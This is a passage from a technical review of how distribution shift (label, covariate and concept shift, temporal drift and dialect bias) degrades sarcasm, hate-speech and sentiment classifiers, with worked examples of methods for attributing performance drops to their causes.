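Label shift is the only cause whose share of the drop in performance can be calculated with a formula. In the worked example, it explains the whole drop in precision from 80 to 31 percent, because nothing else changes. In the comparison between older datasets and iSarcasm, it explains roughly a quarter to a third of the drop for the two models that have balanced scores.

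Human errors give a rough estimate of how much of a model's error comes from missing context and disputed labels together. On SARC, the average reader misclassified about 17 percent of the comments, and the model without fine-tuning misclassified about 30 percent. If the model got wrong every comment that the average reader did, those comments would account for 17 of its 30 percentage points of error, or a little over half. The size of the real overlap is unknown, although Wallace and colleagues found that people and classifiers tend to have trouble with the same comments. The majority vote also did better than individual readers, so some of the 17 points come from gaps in one person's knowledge that a model with more information might fill.

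This half can't be divided further into disputed labels and missing context, because the same error can count as both. When an observer misses an author's sarcasm, their labels conflict, but the observer may have missed it only because the text left something out. Showing observers the missing context and asking again would separate the two causes, since only disagreements about the meaning of sarcasm should remain.

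Shortcuts, unfamiliar kinds of sarcasm and weak inference together account for the other 13 points, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Experiments that alter a cue, such as the pitch of a voice, show that models use shortcuts, but they don't measure how many errors those shortcuts cause on ordinary texts. When BERT's F-score falls from 0.77 on debate posts to about 0.45 elsewhere, the style of the sarcasm, the source of the labels and how well angry words signal sarcasm may all have changed at once.

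Even with better experiments, the shares of errors attributed to each cause may not add up to 100 percent, because a single error can have two causes that must both be removed to fix it. For example, a detector that relies on angry words will misclassify a calm sarcastic reply even when given the missing context, and a detector that doesn't rely on them will still misclassify it without that context.

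## Why classifiers fail on new topics, times and communities

The sarcasm detector trained on debate posts failed on tweets and television dialogue, but those datasets differed in topic, style and labelling all at once. People often call this kind of failure a problem with "novel context". The phrase covers at least five different changes:

| What is new | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
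| Topic or source | A classifier trained on tweets about a cooking show meets tweets about an election | Cues tied to the old topic stop working |
| Labelling rules | One dataset counts all insults as abuse, another only hatred of groups | The same text needs a different label |
| Time | "Gammon" turns from a word for ham into a political insult | New words carry no evidence, and old words can carry the wrong evidence |
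| Community | Speakers of a dialect use a word that outsiders find rude | The model learns the outsiders' judgment |
| Class | A travel assistant receives a request for music | None of the labels is correct |

### Abuse and sentiment datasets

Datasets of online abuse usually differ in both topic and labelling rules. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on several English hate speech datasets. They included versions of RoBERTa that other researchers had fine-tuned on Dynabench, a dataset built over several rounds from examples meant to fool a model. The table shows macro F-scores, which average the F-scores for hateful and non-hateful texts, for the versions from the first and fourth rounds and for Perspective, the commercial service tested in *HateCheck*.

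| Test set | RoBERTa, round 1 | RoBERTa, round 4 | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynabench | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| HateCheck | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| HateXplain | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Reddit posts from Singapore, 2017–2022 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The extra rounds of training helped a lot on Dynabench and HateCheck but very little on the other datasets. Vidgen and Waseem worked on both Dynabench and HateCheck, so the datasets probably share a definition of hate. The others have different aims. HateXplain, for example, focuses on offensiveness, while the Implicit Hate Corpus collects hatred expressed indirectly. Fortuna, Soler and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared public datasets and found that they define equivalent concepts in many different ways.

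If two datasets' labels would differ on 15 percent of texts, a classifier that reproduces the first dataset's labels perfectly will score 85 percent on the second. This is concept shift, even though the words mean the same thing in both datasets. Di Bonaventura and colleagues introduced another mismatch by asking the prompted models whether a text was "respectful" or "toxic" and scoring the answers against labels for hate. Swearing at a referee, for example, is toxic but isn't hate speech by most definitions.

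In an older Twitter dataset by Waseem and Hovy, a tweet's topic can become a cue for abuse. Many of the tweets are about *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) quote two in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*: "Zebra undies #MKR chic in pink dress", which the dataset labels as hate, and "OMG fashion parade time #mkr", which it doesn't. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) found in *Detection of Abusive Language* that words like "football" and "commentator" were among the strongest signs of abuse in this dataset because of how its creators had searched for tweets. A classifier that learned these cues would wrongly flag ordinary sports news.

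Sentiment classifiers often transfer better. A classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on film reviews did slightly better on Yelp reviews than on its own test set. People praise films and restaurants with many of the same words, and "positive" means roughly the same thing in both datasets. However, *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) warns that classifiers trained on product reviews may not work well on film or restaurant reviews, because each field has its own vocabulary.

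### How fast classifiers go out of date

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of time on eight language tasks. They kept the test set fixed and changed the period of the training data, so a harder test set could not explain a lower score. They also kept the amount of training data about the same for each period.

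Let $A_t(u)$ be the score on test period $t$ of a model trained on period $u$. Luu and colleagues compared it with $A_t(t)$, the score of a model trained on the test period itself:

$$d_t(u) = \begin{cases} A_t(u) - A_t(t) & \text{if } u \text{ is earlier than } t \\ A_t(t) - A_t(u) & \text{if } u \text{ is later than } t \end{cases}$$

Losses count as negative for models trained on data from before the test period and positive for models trained on data from after it, so a straight line can fit both. The slope of this line, averaged over test periods, is the number of points lost per time step. A GPT-2 model that identified the party of American politicians from their tweets lost 7.72 points of F-score per year. A model that predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews lost 0.26 points per year.

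The losses for the politicians' tweets were large in both directions:

| Fine-tuned on tweets from | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. But this label shift can explain only a small part of the fall. If the language of each party's tweets had stayed the same, the 2015 model would have correctly classified the same share of each party's tweets in 2020. Even if all its errors in 2015 had been on Democrats' tweets, reversing a 2:1 ratio would have lowered its score only to about 85. Its actual score was 48.4, about what random guessing would get.

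Unfamiliar words don't explain much of the failure either. When Luu and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020 before fine-tuning it on the 2015 labels, its score on 2020 tweets rose only from 48.4 to 50.8. Fine-tuned on 2020 labels without the extra pretraining, it scored 78.0. The model apparently needed to learn which party now wrote which kind of tweet. One plausible reason for the change is that the presidency changed hands in 2017. An attack on the president, even in the same words, was a good sign of a Republican author in 2015 and a Democratic one in 2020.

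This reading of the political tweets is an inference, because Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in the task from changes in the language. But it fits the results for restaurant reviews, where vocabulary changed little and a five-star review meant the same thing throughout.

### New events and new meanings

Ushio and Camacho-Collados compared models trained only on earlier tweets with models trained on the same number of examples, including some from the test period. The models without the newer tweets scored on average 4.5 points lower on hate speech, 2.4 lower on finding names, 1.7 lower on working out what a name refers to and 0.8 lower on topics, but no lower on sentiment.

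Ushio and Camacho-Collados suspect that events and names are responsible, and the dates in the hate speech dataset support this. The test tweets cover only 4 to 14 March 2015, and the earlier tweets end on 3 March. English could hardly have changed in eleven days, but the people viewers insult can change as a television contest eliminates contestants. The share of hateful tweets also differed between the two training sets. When the researchers made it equal, newer training data still helped, but by less. Pretraining on tweets from the test period made no consistent difference in the tasks where they could test it.

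Words also change over longer periods. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a lexicon of hateful terms covering more than a century, cites studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on texts from distant periods. A model may have learned nothing about a new word like "doomscrolling". An old word with a new meaning may be worse, because a model that learned "gammon" from recipes has learned the older meaning. According to *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), Lukes and Søgaard (2018) found that words switched between positive and negative over time, which made older sentiment classifiers less accurate.

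Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested new words and new meanings separately. In each of 341 sentence pairs, the second sentence replaced one word of the first with a recent expression that meant the same thing, so the correct label should not change. On average, the 20 models changed their answer in 6.4 percent of pairs with entirely new expressions, 6.5 percent with words derived from existing ones, and 5.3 percent with old words in new senses, such as "ice" for a vehicle with a combustion engine. For GPT-4o, the figures were 6.5, 11.4 and 8.5 percent, in the same order.

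These results don't show that new meanings are easier. Judging by the percentages, that category has only 47 pairs, so one pair changes a model's rate by about two points. The averages also include models that gave every sentence the same label, so their answers could not change. There was also no control with ordinary synonyms, which would show how often models change their answer after any replacement.

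### A fall that comes mostly from label shift

In the same study, most models became worse at detecting hateful posts between 2017 and 2022 and better at recognising harmless ones. For mT0-large, an open model, the F-score fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for hateful posts and rose from 0.55 to 0.63 for harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older meanings of words. Label shift would also produce this pattern, and their published scores make it possible to check that explanation.

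One model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post, apparently because it called every post respectful. If $s$ is the share of non-hateful posts, such a model has a precision of $s$ and a recall of 1 for that class, so

$$F = \frac{2s}{1 + s}$$

Its scores of 0.671 and 0.828 imply that about 50 percent of the posts were non-hateful in 2017 and 71 percent in 2022. Combining these shares with another model's two F-scores gives the proportion of each class that it got right:

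| Model and year | Hateful posts detected | Harmless posts left alone | F-score for hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-large, 2017 | 49% | 56% | 0.50 |
| mT0-large, 2022 | 49% | 56% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, 2017 | 81% | 69% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 2022 | 81% | 64% | 0.60 |

By this estimate, mT0-large did not get worse. Its F-score fell because hateful posts had become rarer, which leaves more harmless posts to flag by mistake. For GPT-4o, label shift explains about four-fifths of the fall, and the rest comes from a higher rate of false alarms. Changes in meaning may still affect particular words, but these yearly scores are not good evidence that they do.

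### Dialects and identity terms

A classifier can also fail a community that was present in its training data. In African American English (AAE), some words that outsiders find offensive can be friendly or neutral. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that features of AAE correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used Twitter datasets. Models trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if the tweets were in AAE or by people who identified as African American.

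Annotators are part of the cause. In an experiment, Sap and colleagues told some annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English (AAE), and those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweet's words were the same, so the annotators who weren't told had lacked information about the speaker. The labels come from observers who may not know how the author's community uses a word.

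This failure can occur without distribution shift. The classifier reproduces the annotators' mistakes, which count as correct on a held-out test because the test labels contain the same mistakes. More data labeled by the same annotators would make the classifier better at reproducing those mistakes. However, Sap and colleagues estimated dialect from a tweet's vocabulary, so their groups may also differ in topic and in how much people swear. The experiment with annotators is stronger evidence because it compares judgments of the same tweets.

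Words for groups of people cause a different problem, because they can mislead a classifier even when the labels are accurate. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments in a dataset from Wikipedia discussions but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. A classifier trained on such data can label "I am a gay man" as toxic, though most annotators would agree that it is harmless. The correlation is unlikely to hold in a forum where gay people talk about their own lives.

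CivilComments lets researchers measure accuracy for such comments separately. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) included it in *WILDS*, a collection of tests for distribution shift. They combined each of eight identity categories, such as Muslim, Black and female, with each of the two labels to make 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. A small version of BERT with ordinary training correctly classified about 92.2 percent of all comments but only 56.0 percent of those in its worst group. As in the comparison of generative and discriminative classifiers, part of this gap may come from how rarely the model predicts "toxic" rather than from identity terms.

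### Why a fixed set of labels cannot express "none of these"

Sometimes the new text belongs to a class that did not exist during training. For example, journalists began writing about COVID-19 only after the outbreak in December 2019 (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2026, *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*). A news classifier from 2018 could only assign those articles to one of its existing topics.

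The usual last step of a neural classifier leaves it no alternative. It computes a score $z_k$ for each of its $K$ labels and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so with $K$ labels, at least one gets $1/K$ or more. They also depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a travel assistant has two labels, "book flight" and "check weather". Scores of 5 and 0 give "book flight" a probability of 99.3 percent, and so do scores of −5 and −10. If someone asks for "music for my flight", the assistant may choose "book flight" with high confidence only because the request is more like a booking than a question about the weather.

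A simple remedy is to reject a text when its highest class probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$, which Yang and colleagues write as $\max_y P(y \mid x) < \epsilon$. This rule would not catch the request for music. Costache and colleagues explain that even where the rule works, the threshold is hard to set because nobody knows in advance how many texts will belong to new classes. A threshold that is useful when many texts are unknown can make mostly wrong rejections when few are. Suppose a threshold rejects 90 percent of unknown requests and 5 percent of familiar ones, and the assistant receives 10,000 requests. If 1 percent are unknown, it correctly rejects 90 and wrongly rejects 495. If 20 percent are unknown, it correctly rejects 1,800 and wrongly rejects 400.

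Developers can instead add a class for "other" and train it on texts that fit none of the labels. This works only to the extent that those examples resemble the new texts. If the developers know a new class by name but have no examples, they can use a model trained for natural language inference to test whether the text entails "The previous text is about politics", and repeat the test for each class. A person who prompts a large language model can add "none of these" to the list of labels, but the model may still choose another label when none fits.

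Another method detects unusual texts first and classifies the rest. It can reject too many texts, because a text can be unusual in style without belonging to a new class. A detector trained only on formal news may reject an informal report about sports, even though "sports" is one of the labels. Costache and colleagues know of no complete system for text that both finds new classes and sorts texts into them. Such a system would also have to choose new classes that fit the existing ones. For example, "culture" fits alongside "sports" and "politics", but "breaking news" overlaps with both.

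### What changes when different people write the prompts

A chatbot's users also change over time. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They trained 81 models on prompts and answers from particular periods, user groups or places, then tested them on prompts from other periods, groups or places, in 192 combinations. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of a model trained on data from the target distribution.

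Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 on MAUVE, a measure that approaches 1 when two collections of text are alike.

| What changed | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Geography | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate was 73 percent. (Seegmiller and Preum also give the figure for user groups as 88 percent.) A loss means that GPT-4o preferred the answer of a model with better-matched training data. Both answers may have been good, so a 73 percent loss rate doesn't mean that the models failed on 73 percent of the prompts. Two equally good models that tied in 16 percent of comparisons would each lose 42 percent, so the 44 percent loss rate for shifts in time is a small disadvantage.

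Prompts differed less between user groups than between time periods, yet the loss rates were far higher for user groups, so the amount of shift can't explain the difference in loss rates. The design of the two comparisons probably explains some of it. In the time comparison, both models trained on the early months, and the competitor's data extended later. In the user comparison, the competitor had trained on other prompts from the same group it was tested on. Some heavy users also sent the same template repeatedly with small changes, so the competitor could have trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

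The task was to write an open-ended answer, so we can't infer a text classifier's accuracy from these rates. But the study shows that the prompts vary greatly depending on who writes them and when. A classifier that sorts such prompts would be subject to the same change in $P(X)$, though its labels might still be easy to predict.

### When better models are better everywhere

All these failures could suggest that accuracy on familiar data says nothing about accuracy elsewhere. But Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the two often rise together. They compared many models on pairs of datasets, mostly of images, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, many of the plots were close to a straight line:

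$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the pair of datasets. A model can lie exactly on the line and still lose 20 points on the new data. The line means only that if one model beats another on the old data, it will usually do so on the new data too.

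Di Bonaventura and colleagues report the opposite for hate speech, but their data support the pattern that Miller and colleagues found. They ranked their 20 models on four standard benchmarks and on the Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and report negative correlations between the rankings, such as −0.27 for HateCheck. The scores in their own tables give a correlation of about +0.70 for HateCheck and between +0.66 and +0.75 for all four benchmarks, so the published coefficients look like a calculation error.

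Pretraining can also narrow the gap. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found that pretrained transformers lost less accuracy under shift than older kinds of model, although larger ones were not always more robust. In the hate speech study, the largest FLAN-T5 model did better on the Reddit posts than the smaller ones, and GPT-4o scored highest. These higher scores don't necessarily mean a smaller gap, and none of these models is current.

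In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark covering five language tasks, including sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. For each task, they trained models on one dataset and tested them on three others. As accuracy on the original dataset rose, accuracy on the others often rose too, sometimes at a constant rate and sometimes at a rate that changed partway. In some cases, though, it fell at first and rose only later.

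A fall like this is expected when models improve by learning a shortcut that reverses in the new data, as the line added by the airline's app did. The pattern also fails when models have nearly the same accuracy on the old data, as with the 100 BERT models that differed widely on HANS, or when training improves a model on only one kind of text. For example, training RoBERTa on three more rounds of Dynabench raised its score on that dataset by 0.23 but slightly lowered its score on the Reddit posts.

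Yuan and colleagues found that, with enough training data, small fine-tuned models clearly beat large language models on the small models' training dataset, but large models given a few examples in the prompt did better on the other datasets. The fine-tuned models had learned patterns specific to one dataset, including its accidental cues and its annotators' idea of the label, and some of those patterns were useful only there.

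## How to separate the causes of a performance drop

A classifier often does worse on new data for several reasons at once, and a developer who wants to fix it needs to know how much each one contributes. Suppose a sentiment classifier that learned from posts on one forum (the source) is put to work on another (the target):

| | Share on source | Error on source | Share on target | Error on target |
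|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal posts | 80% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Ironic posts | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| All posts | | 10% | | 22.5% |

The error rate has risen by 12.5 points. Ironic posts have become more common, and the classifier also misreads a larger share of them.

To measure the effect of the new mix, a developer can apply it to the old error rates. This gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 17.5 percent, so the mix accounts for 7.5 points and the changed relation between ironic posts and their labels accounts for the other 5. But the developer could also apply the new error rates to the old mix. This gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 percent, so the changed relation accounts for 2 points and the mix for 10.5.

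The answers differ by 3 points because the changes amplify each other. The share of ironic posts rises by 30 points and their error rate by 10, so the interaction adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. These points count toward whichever change the developer makes last. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, averages each change's contribution over the possible orders. It assigns 9 points to the mix and 3.5 to the relation.

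The average divides the drop fairly between the causes, but it doesn't predict how much fixing one of them would reduce the error. Bringing the error on irony back to 30 percent would lower the target error from 22.5 to 17.5 percent, which is 5 points rather than the average of 3.5.

How the drop divides between causes also depends on how finely the developer sorts the posts. Suppose the classifier misreads 50 percent of dry irony and 20 percent of obvious irony on both forums. If one-third of the ironic posts on the source are dry and two-thirds of those on the target are, the error on irony rises from 30 to 40 percent without any change in the relation. If the developer separates dry from obvious irony, making three kinds of post instead of two, the change in the mix accounts for all 12.5 points. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that a dataset may combine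 several domains, such as texts in different dialects, without its creator knowing.

### Comparing errors on shared texts

Real posts don't arrive sorted by kind, so a practical method has to work from the texts themselves. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare a model's errors on inputs that are common in both the source distribution $P$ and the target distribution $Q$. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on text $x$ when the label comes from the source, and $R_Q(x)$ the same for the target. If $S$ is a distribution over the shared texts, the total change in loss is

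$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the harder familiar texts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{texts rare or absent in the source}}$$

They give a text a high weight in $S$ only if it is reasonably common in both distributions:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

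On the forums, this makes 68 percent of the shared posts literal and 32 percent ironic. The three terms are then 2.9, 3.2 and 6.4 points. The mix therefore accounts for 9.3 points and the relation for 3.2, which is close to the Shapley values.

The developer can avoid estimating $p$ and $q$ directly by training a second classifier to predict which forum a post came from, using equal numbers of posts from each. The developer then weights each post by the estimated probability that it came from the other forum, so posts that clearly belong to one forum count for very little.

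Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict employment from census data. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, the method attributed most of the performance drop to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66 to 73 percent. When the training data over-represented young people but still included older ones, the term for familiar but harder inputs was larger, and reweighting the existing examples raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

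The method needs some labelled examples from the target and enough overlap between the two distributions. Too little overlap is a serious problem for text, because almost every post is unique. If the second classifier can nearly always identify a post's forum from its slang, the estimate of the changed relation depends on a handful of posts. For texts that occur only on the target, the method has no earlier relation to compare with, so it counts all their extra errors as a change in the mix, even if people there use the labels differently.

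A developer can increase the overlap by comparing the model's internal representations instead of the texts, but the attribution then depends on the representation. Cai and colleagues studied a satellite image classifier trained to make its representations of old and new images hard to tell apart. A shift in the representations accounted for less of its performance drop than with ordinary training, but a changed relation between representations and labels accounted for more. Its accuracy on the new images was no better.

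The method also identifies a kind of shift rather than a cause. In the airline example without sarcasm, the new use of the app changes only which wordings appear with the app line, so the whole drop counts as covariate shift. But the drop also requires the classifier to rely on a shortcut, which can only be found by testing the classifier.

### Attribution with a causal graph

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values for any number of changes. They need a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and they treat each step in it as a separate distribution that may have changed. Let $V(C)$ be the change in average loss if only the distributions in the set $C$ switch from source to target. With $n$ distributions in the full set $D$, the share of distribution $d$ is

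$$\text{Attr}(d) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{C \subseteq D \setminus \{d\}} \binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1} \left[V(C \cup \{d\}) - V(C)\right]$$

For the forums, $n$ is 2 and the formula averages the results from the two orders. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of distributions, since ten of them have 1,024 possible sets. Zhang and colleagues estimate $V$ for combinations that never occurred by reweighting the source examples, which works only if the source contains every kind of example found in the target.

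The causal graph matters because the same data can require different attributions. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which either a label causes a feature or the feature causes the label, and the average of the cause shifts. A simple linear model's error increases by the same amount in both cases. The shift in whichever variable is the cause is responsible for the increase, but it generally isn't possible to tell from observational data which variable that is.

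In the spam example, the label comes before the text, as author labels usually do. A fall in the share of spam is therefore a single change in $P(Y)$, and a developer should attribute all the spam filter's errors to it. If the developer assumes that the text comes first, the same fall appears as two changes, one in $P(X)$ and one in $P(Y \mid X)$. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in their test with a wrong causal graph.

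The researchers also tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and used in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, and the method attributed 29.5 percent of the increase in error to age. Adding more older patients to the training data then removed 36.6 percent of the increase. The two figures should match only roughly, because fixing a cause can reduce the error by more than the Shapley share attributed to it.

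Many developers have no reliable causal graph. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, do without one by fixing the order, changing the inputs first and the relation second. On the forums, this order gives 7.5 points for the inputs and 5 for the relation. Economists have long used similar calculations, such as the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of 1973, to explain income differences between groups. Feng and colleagues warn that a large term for the relation can reflect a real difference in the relation, a difference in how people measured something or defined the outcome, or a missing variable that helps to predict the outcome.

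### Testing for harmed subgroups

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large loss in one group, so Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed SHIFT, a statistical test for subgroups that a shift has harmed. For a changed relation, which they call outcome shift, the null hypothesis is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[R_Q(X) - R_P(X) \mid X \in A\right] \le \tau \quad \text{for every subgroup } A \text{ of at least size } \varepsilon$$

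The user chooses the tolerance $\tau$ and the minimum size $\varepsilon$, so that negligible changes don't set off an alarm. A similar hypothesis covers covariate shift.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a small BERT model fine-tuned on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments. The source data were comments that don't mention women, and the target data were comments that do. Average accuracy was 1.3 percent lower on the target. With $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$ both set to 5 percent, the test found evidence that covariate shift harmed a subgroup, with a reported p-value of 0.00 (presumably less than 0.005). The p-value for outcome shift was 0.83.

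An analysis by GPT-4o and a manual review found that comments about women in the harmed subgroup were more often about politics, society, race and identity. The classifier may have seen too few such comments, or it may have used identity terms as a shortcut. SHIFT doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The 0.83 doesn't mean that there is an 83 percent chance that no outcome shift occurred. It means that results at least as suggestive of harm would be common even if the null hypothesis were true. There are several ways in which the test could have missed a real change:

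- The null hypothesis allows some harm. A fifth of the comments could lose 4 points each on average, or 1 percent of them could lose 20, without making it false.
- The test often misses real effects. In a simulation where the relation had changed for 7.8 percent of the data, SHIFT detected the change in only 56 percent of the trials.
- SHIFT uses one part of the data to find a promising subgroup and tests only that subgroup on the rest. If it picks the wrong one, harm elsewhere goes unnoticed.
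- The simulation had 10 input variables, while the comments were represented by 768 numbers each. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates their proofs rely on tend to become less precise as this number grows.

A confidence interval for the harm would be more informative because it would show how large a change the data can rule out. Testers could also reverse the labels of a known subgroup and check how often SHIFT detects the change. If SHIFT usually detected a planted change of 10 points, a p-value of 0.83 would be decent evidence against a real change of that size.

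A positive result also needs investigation, because it may come from a data error. Singh and colleagues tested a model that predicts hospital readmissions, and SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both covariate and outcome shift. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected it, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant. Retraining the model on the uncorrected data would have fitted it to this error rather than to a real difference between patients.

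### How missing context imitates concept shift

A changed relation between text and label need not mean that words or definitions have changed. Suppose the label depends on the text $X$ and on some context $C$ that the model doesn't see. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid x)$$

The rule $P(y \mid x, c)$ can stay exactly the same while $P(y \mid x)$ changes, because a different context has become more common. Take "Great, another update", and suppose that 90 percent of people who post it after a faulty update are sarcastic, compared with 10 percent after an update that works:

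| | Source forum | Target forum |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that follow a faulty update | 25% | 75% |
| Posts that are sarcastic | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy of always answering "sincere" | 70% | 30% |
| Accuracy of always answering "sarcastic" | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that knows whether the update worked | 90% | 90% |

If the classifier sees only the words, this is concept shift, because the best label for the same text has reversed. Retraining on the target forum would raise accuracy from 30 to 70 percent, but accuracy would fall again as soon as the company fixed its software. A classifier that also sees the context is 90 percent accurate on both forums.

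*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is negative in a laptop review but could be positive in a mascara review. Adding the product domain to the input turns the problem into covariate shift, or removes the shift if the training data already cover both domains.

Statisticians call the error caused by leaving out a relevant variable omitted-variable bias. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) illustrates it with a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity. The model is trained on the general population and then used at a rehabilitation centre for recent smokers. Its predictions become unreliable because nobody recorded who smoked, even if smokers of a given weight have the same risk in both places, and so do non-smokers.

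Cai and colleagues produced this bias deliberately by leaving education out of a model that predicts employment. The model was trained on people in West Virginia and was 70 percent accurate there, but only 61 percent accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The researchers' method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the model's inputs and employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent.

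A hidden variable can also produce a shortcut. In *Hidden Covariate Shift* (2019), the variable was the type of product in Amazon reviews. In the source data, 80 percent of the reviews of one type were positive, compared with 20 percent for the other. In the target data, half the reviews of each type were positive. Reviewers had not changed how they expressed approval, but the type of product no longer predicted the label. Accuracy was 71.1 percent without adjustment for the shift and between 75.8 and 78.1 percent with three kinds of adjustment.

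*When Shift Happens* (2025) explains that a change in one hidden variable can produce label shift, covariate shift and concept shift together. For instance, a bad software release could change how many people complain, what they write about and how often they use "great" sarcastically. Counting the kinds of shift therefore doesn't reveal the number of causes.

Checking whether the mix of texts has changed can sometimes narrow down the explanations. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) compares a hidden cause with selection, where a variable affects which cases enter the data. In its simplest example, a change in the hidden cause alters the relation between the observed cause and its effect but not the distribution of the observed cause, while a change in selection alters both. So if readers' labels for the same posts have changed but the mix of posts hasn't,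 a new way of selecting posts by label is an unlikely explanation. This reasoning assumes that the hidden cause is independent of the text, which would not be true of the bad release.

Whether a change counts as missing context or true concept shift depends partly on how it is described. When a platform changes its rules on spam, "which rules apply" could count as missing context. But telling a classifier that the new rules apply doesn't help if it has never seen examples labelled under them. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common each label is, describes concept shift as the hardest kind of shift because no learning procedure can prepare for arbitrary changes in what the labels mean.

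### How much unseen variables could matter

A developer may suspect that context is missing but be unable to measure it. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) calculates how much the missing context could harm performance. Missing context here includes information from outside the text, such as facts about the writer, and information in the text that the model's internal representation has lost.

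The calculation starts from labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts. A standard method estimates the target loss by giving more weight to source texts whose representations are common in the target, and combines this with a model that predicts the loss. The estimate will be wrong if the source and target also differ in ways that the representation leaves out. Lin and colleagues limit the size of this error:

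$$|\text{estimated loss} - \text{true loss}| \le \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

The data determine $\sigma$ and $\nu$. The typical error in predicting the loss from the representation is $\sigma$, while $\nu$ grows as the weights become more uneven. The other three quantities describe the omitted variables:

- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that the omitted variables would explain.
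- $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which including them would increase the average squared weight.
- $\rho$ is the strength of the correlation between their effect on the predicted loss and their effect on the weights.

In the forums example, if the representation records only whether a post is ironic, the standard method predicts a target error of 17.5 percent, which is 5 points too low. Since $\sigma$ is 0.28 and $\nu$ is 1.25, the omitted variables need a combined strength $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D$ of at least 0.14 to explain the difference. The distinction between dry and obvious irony is just strong enough, because it would explain 5 percent of the remaining variation in errors and increase the average squared weight by 40 percent. With a perfect correlation ($\rho = 1$), its combined strength would be $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.40}$, or 0.14.

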